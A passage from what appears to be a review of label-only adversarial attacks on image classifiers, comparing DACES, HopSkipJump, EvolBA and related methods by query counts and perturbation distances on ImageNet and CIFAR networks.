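DACES had its largest leads over HopSkipJump on the adversarially trained ResNets. The original HopSkipJump searches every pixel, and Garcia and colleagues found that coarse grids helped it most on an adversarially trained ImageNet network. DACES's smaller search space could therefore account for much of its lead. Running HopSkipJump on DACES's tiles would test this, but Duwe and colleagues didn't include that combination.

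Their CIFAR-100 results support the same conclusion. The images have only 3,072 values, so they ran DACES without reducing the search space, and it lost its lead. HopSkipJump had the shortest average distance after 30,000 queries, 0.41 compared with 0.45 for DACES. On the three convolutional networks, HopSkipJump's median distances at 10,000 queries were 0.11 to 0.14, compared with 0.45 to 0.54 for DACES.

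CGBA did better than HopSkipJump by one measure, with the smallest average area under the distance curve. This was mainly because of its results on a vision transformer that takes CIFAR images enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels. Poor settings may also have worsened DACES's results, since Duwe and colleagues reused its ImageNet configuration and changed only the step size, which they divided by ten.

### CMA-ES on every pixel

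*EvolBA* (Tajima and Ono, 2024) used CMA-ES to run a full-size label-only search on ImageNet, adjusting all 150,528 values, which Duwe and colleagues later considered infeasible. Like HopSkipJump, EvolBA samples around a point on the boundary, moves along an average direction and returns by binary search. It also reverses the sign of samples that the classifier labels correctly, so its direction is similar to HopSkipJump's gradient estimate. The main differences are that EvolBA weights samples by their distance from the original image and adapts the variance of each pixel value.

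Adapting the variances seems to have helped only a little. In a test on ten images, making CMA-ES learn them about a thousand times faster than usual reduced the final distance from 2.37 to 2.19.

Tajima and Ono compared EvolBA with HopSkipJump and the original boundary attack on 50 images. All three searched the full pixel space, so the table compares optimizers within the same search space. It gives mean l2 distances after 2,000 and 30,000 queries.

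| Network | EvolBA | HopSkipJump | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 20.3, then 3.1 | 16.1, then 3.3 | 75.8, then 3.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9, then 3.5 | 19.2, then 3.1 | 65.5, then 4.3 |
| ViT | 29.0, then 3.1 | 21.4, then 3.4 | 72.2, then 3.7 |
| Inception v3 | 21.5, then 1.9 | 50.3, then 31.5 | 75.7, then 2.1 |

On the first three networks, the boundary attack's adversarial images were three to five times as far from the originals as HopSkipJump's after 2,000 queries, but no more than 40% farther after 30,000. EvolBA and HopSkipJump ended within 15% of each other. On Inception v3, HopSkipJump did so much worse than the boundary attack that the result may reflect a problem with the set-up, although Tajima and Ono attribute it to HopSkipJump's tendency to get stuck.

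The starting point again mattered only early on. Tajima and Ono replaced the random starting image with a blurred copy of the original image, overlaid with the fine detail of a fractal. On VGG-19, this reduced the distance after 2,000 queries from 20.3 to 15.7, but the difference had almost vanished by 30,000 queries.

Both studies include HopSkipJump, which allows a rough comparison between CMA-ES with tiles and CMA-ES on every pixel. The table shows how much larger (+) or smaller (−) each attack's distance was than HopSkipJump's.

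| Network | DACES with tiles, 10,000 queries | EvolBA, 10,000 queries | DACES with tiles, 30,000 queries | EvolBA, 30,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −35% | +16% | −16% | +15% |
| VGG | −12% | +14% | +12% | −6% |
| ViT | −31% | +8% | −14% | −9% |

At 10,000 queries, the tiled attack was ahead of HopSkipJump on all three networks, while the full-size attack was behind it. By 30,000, the tiled attack was still clearly ahead of the full-size one only on ResNet-50. This would make sense if tiles help an attack find useful directions quickly but rule out the finer changes it needs later. The evidence is indirect because one study reports medians and the other means, they use different VGG networks, and DACES has improvements besides its tiles. Running DACES on every pixel of the same ImageNet images would measure the effect of the tiles directly, and EvolBA's results suggest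 this is feasible.
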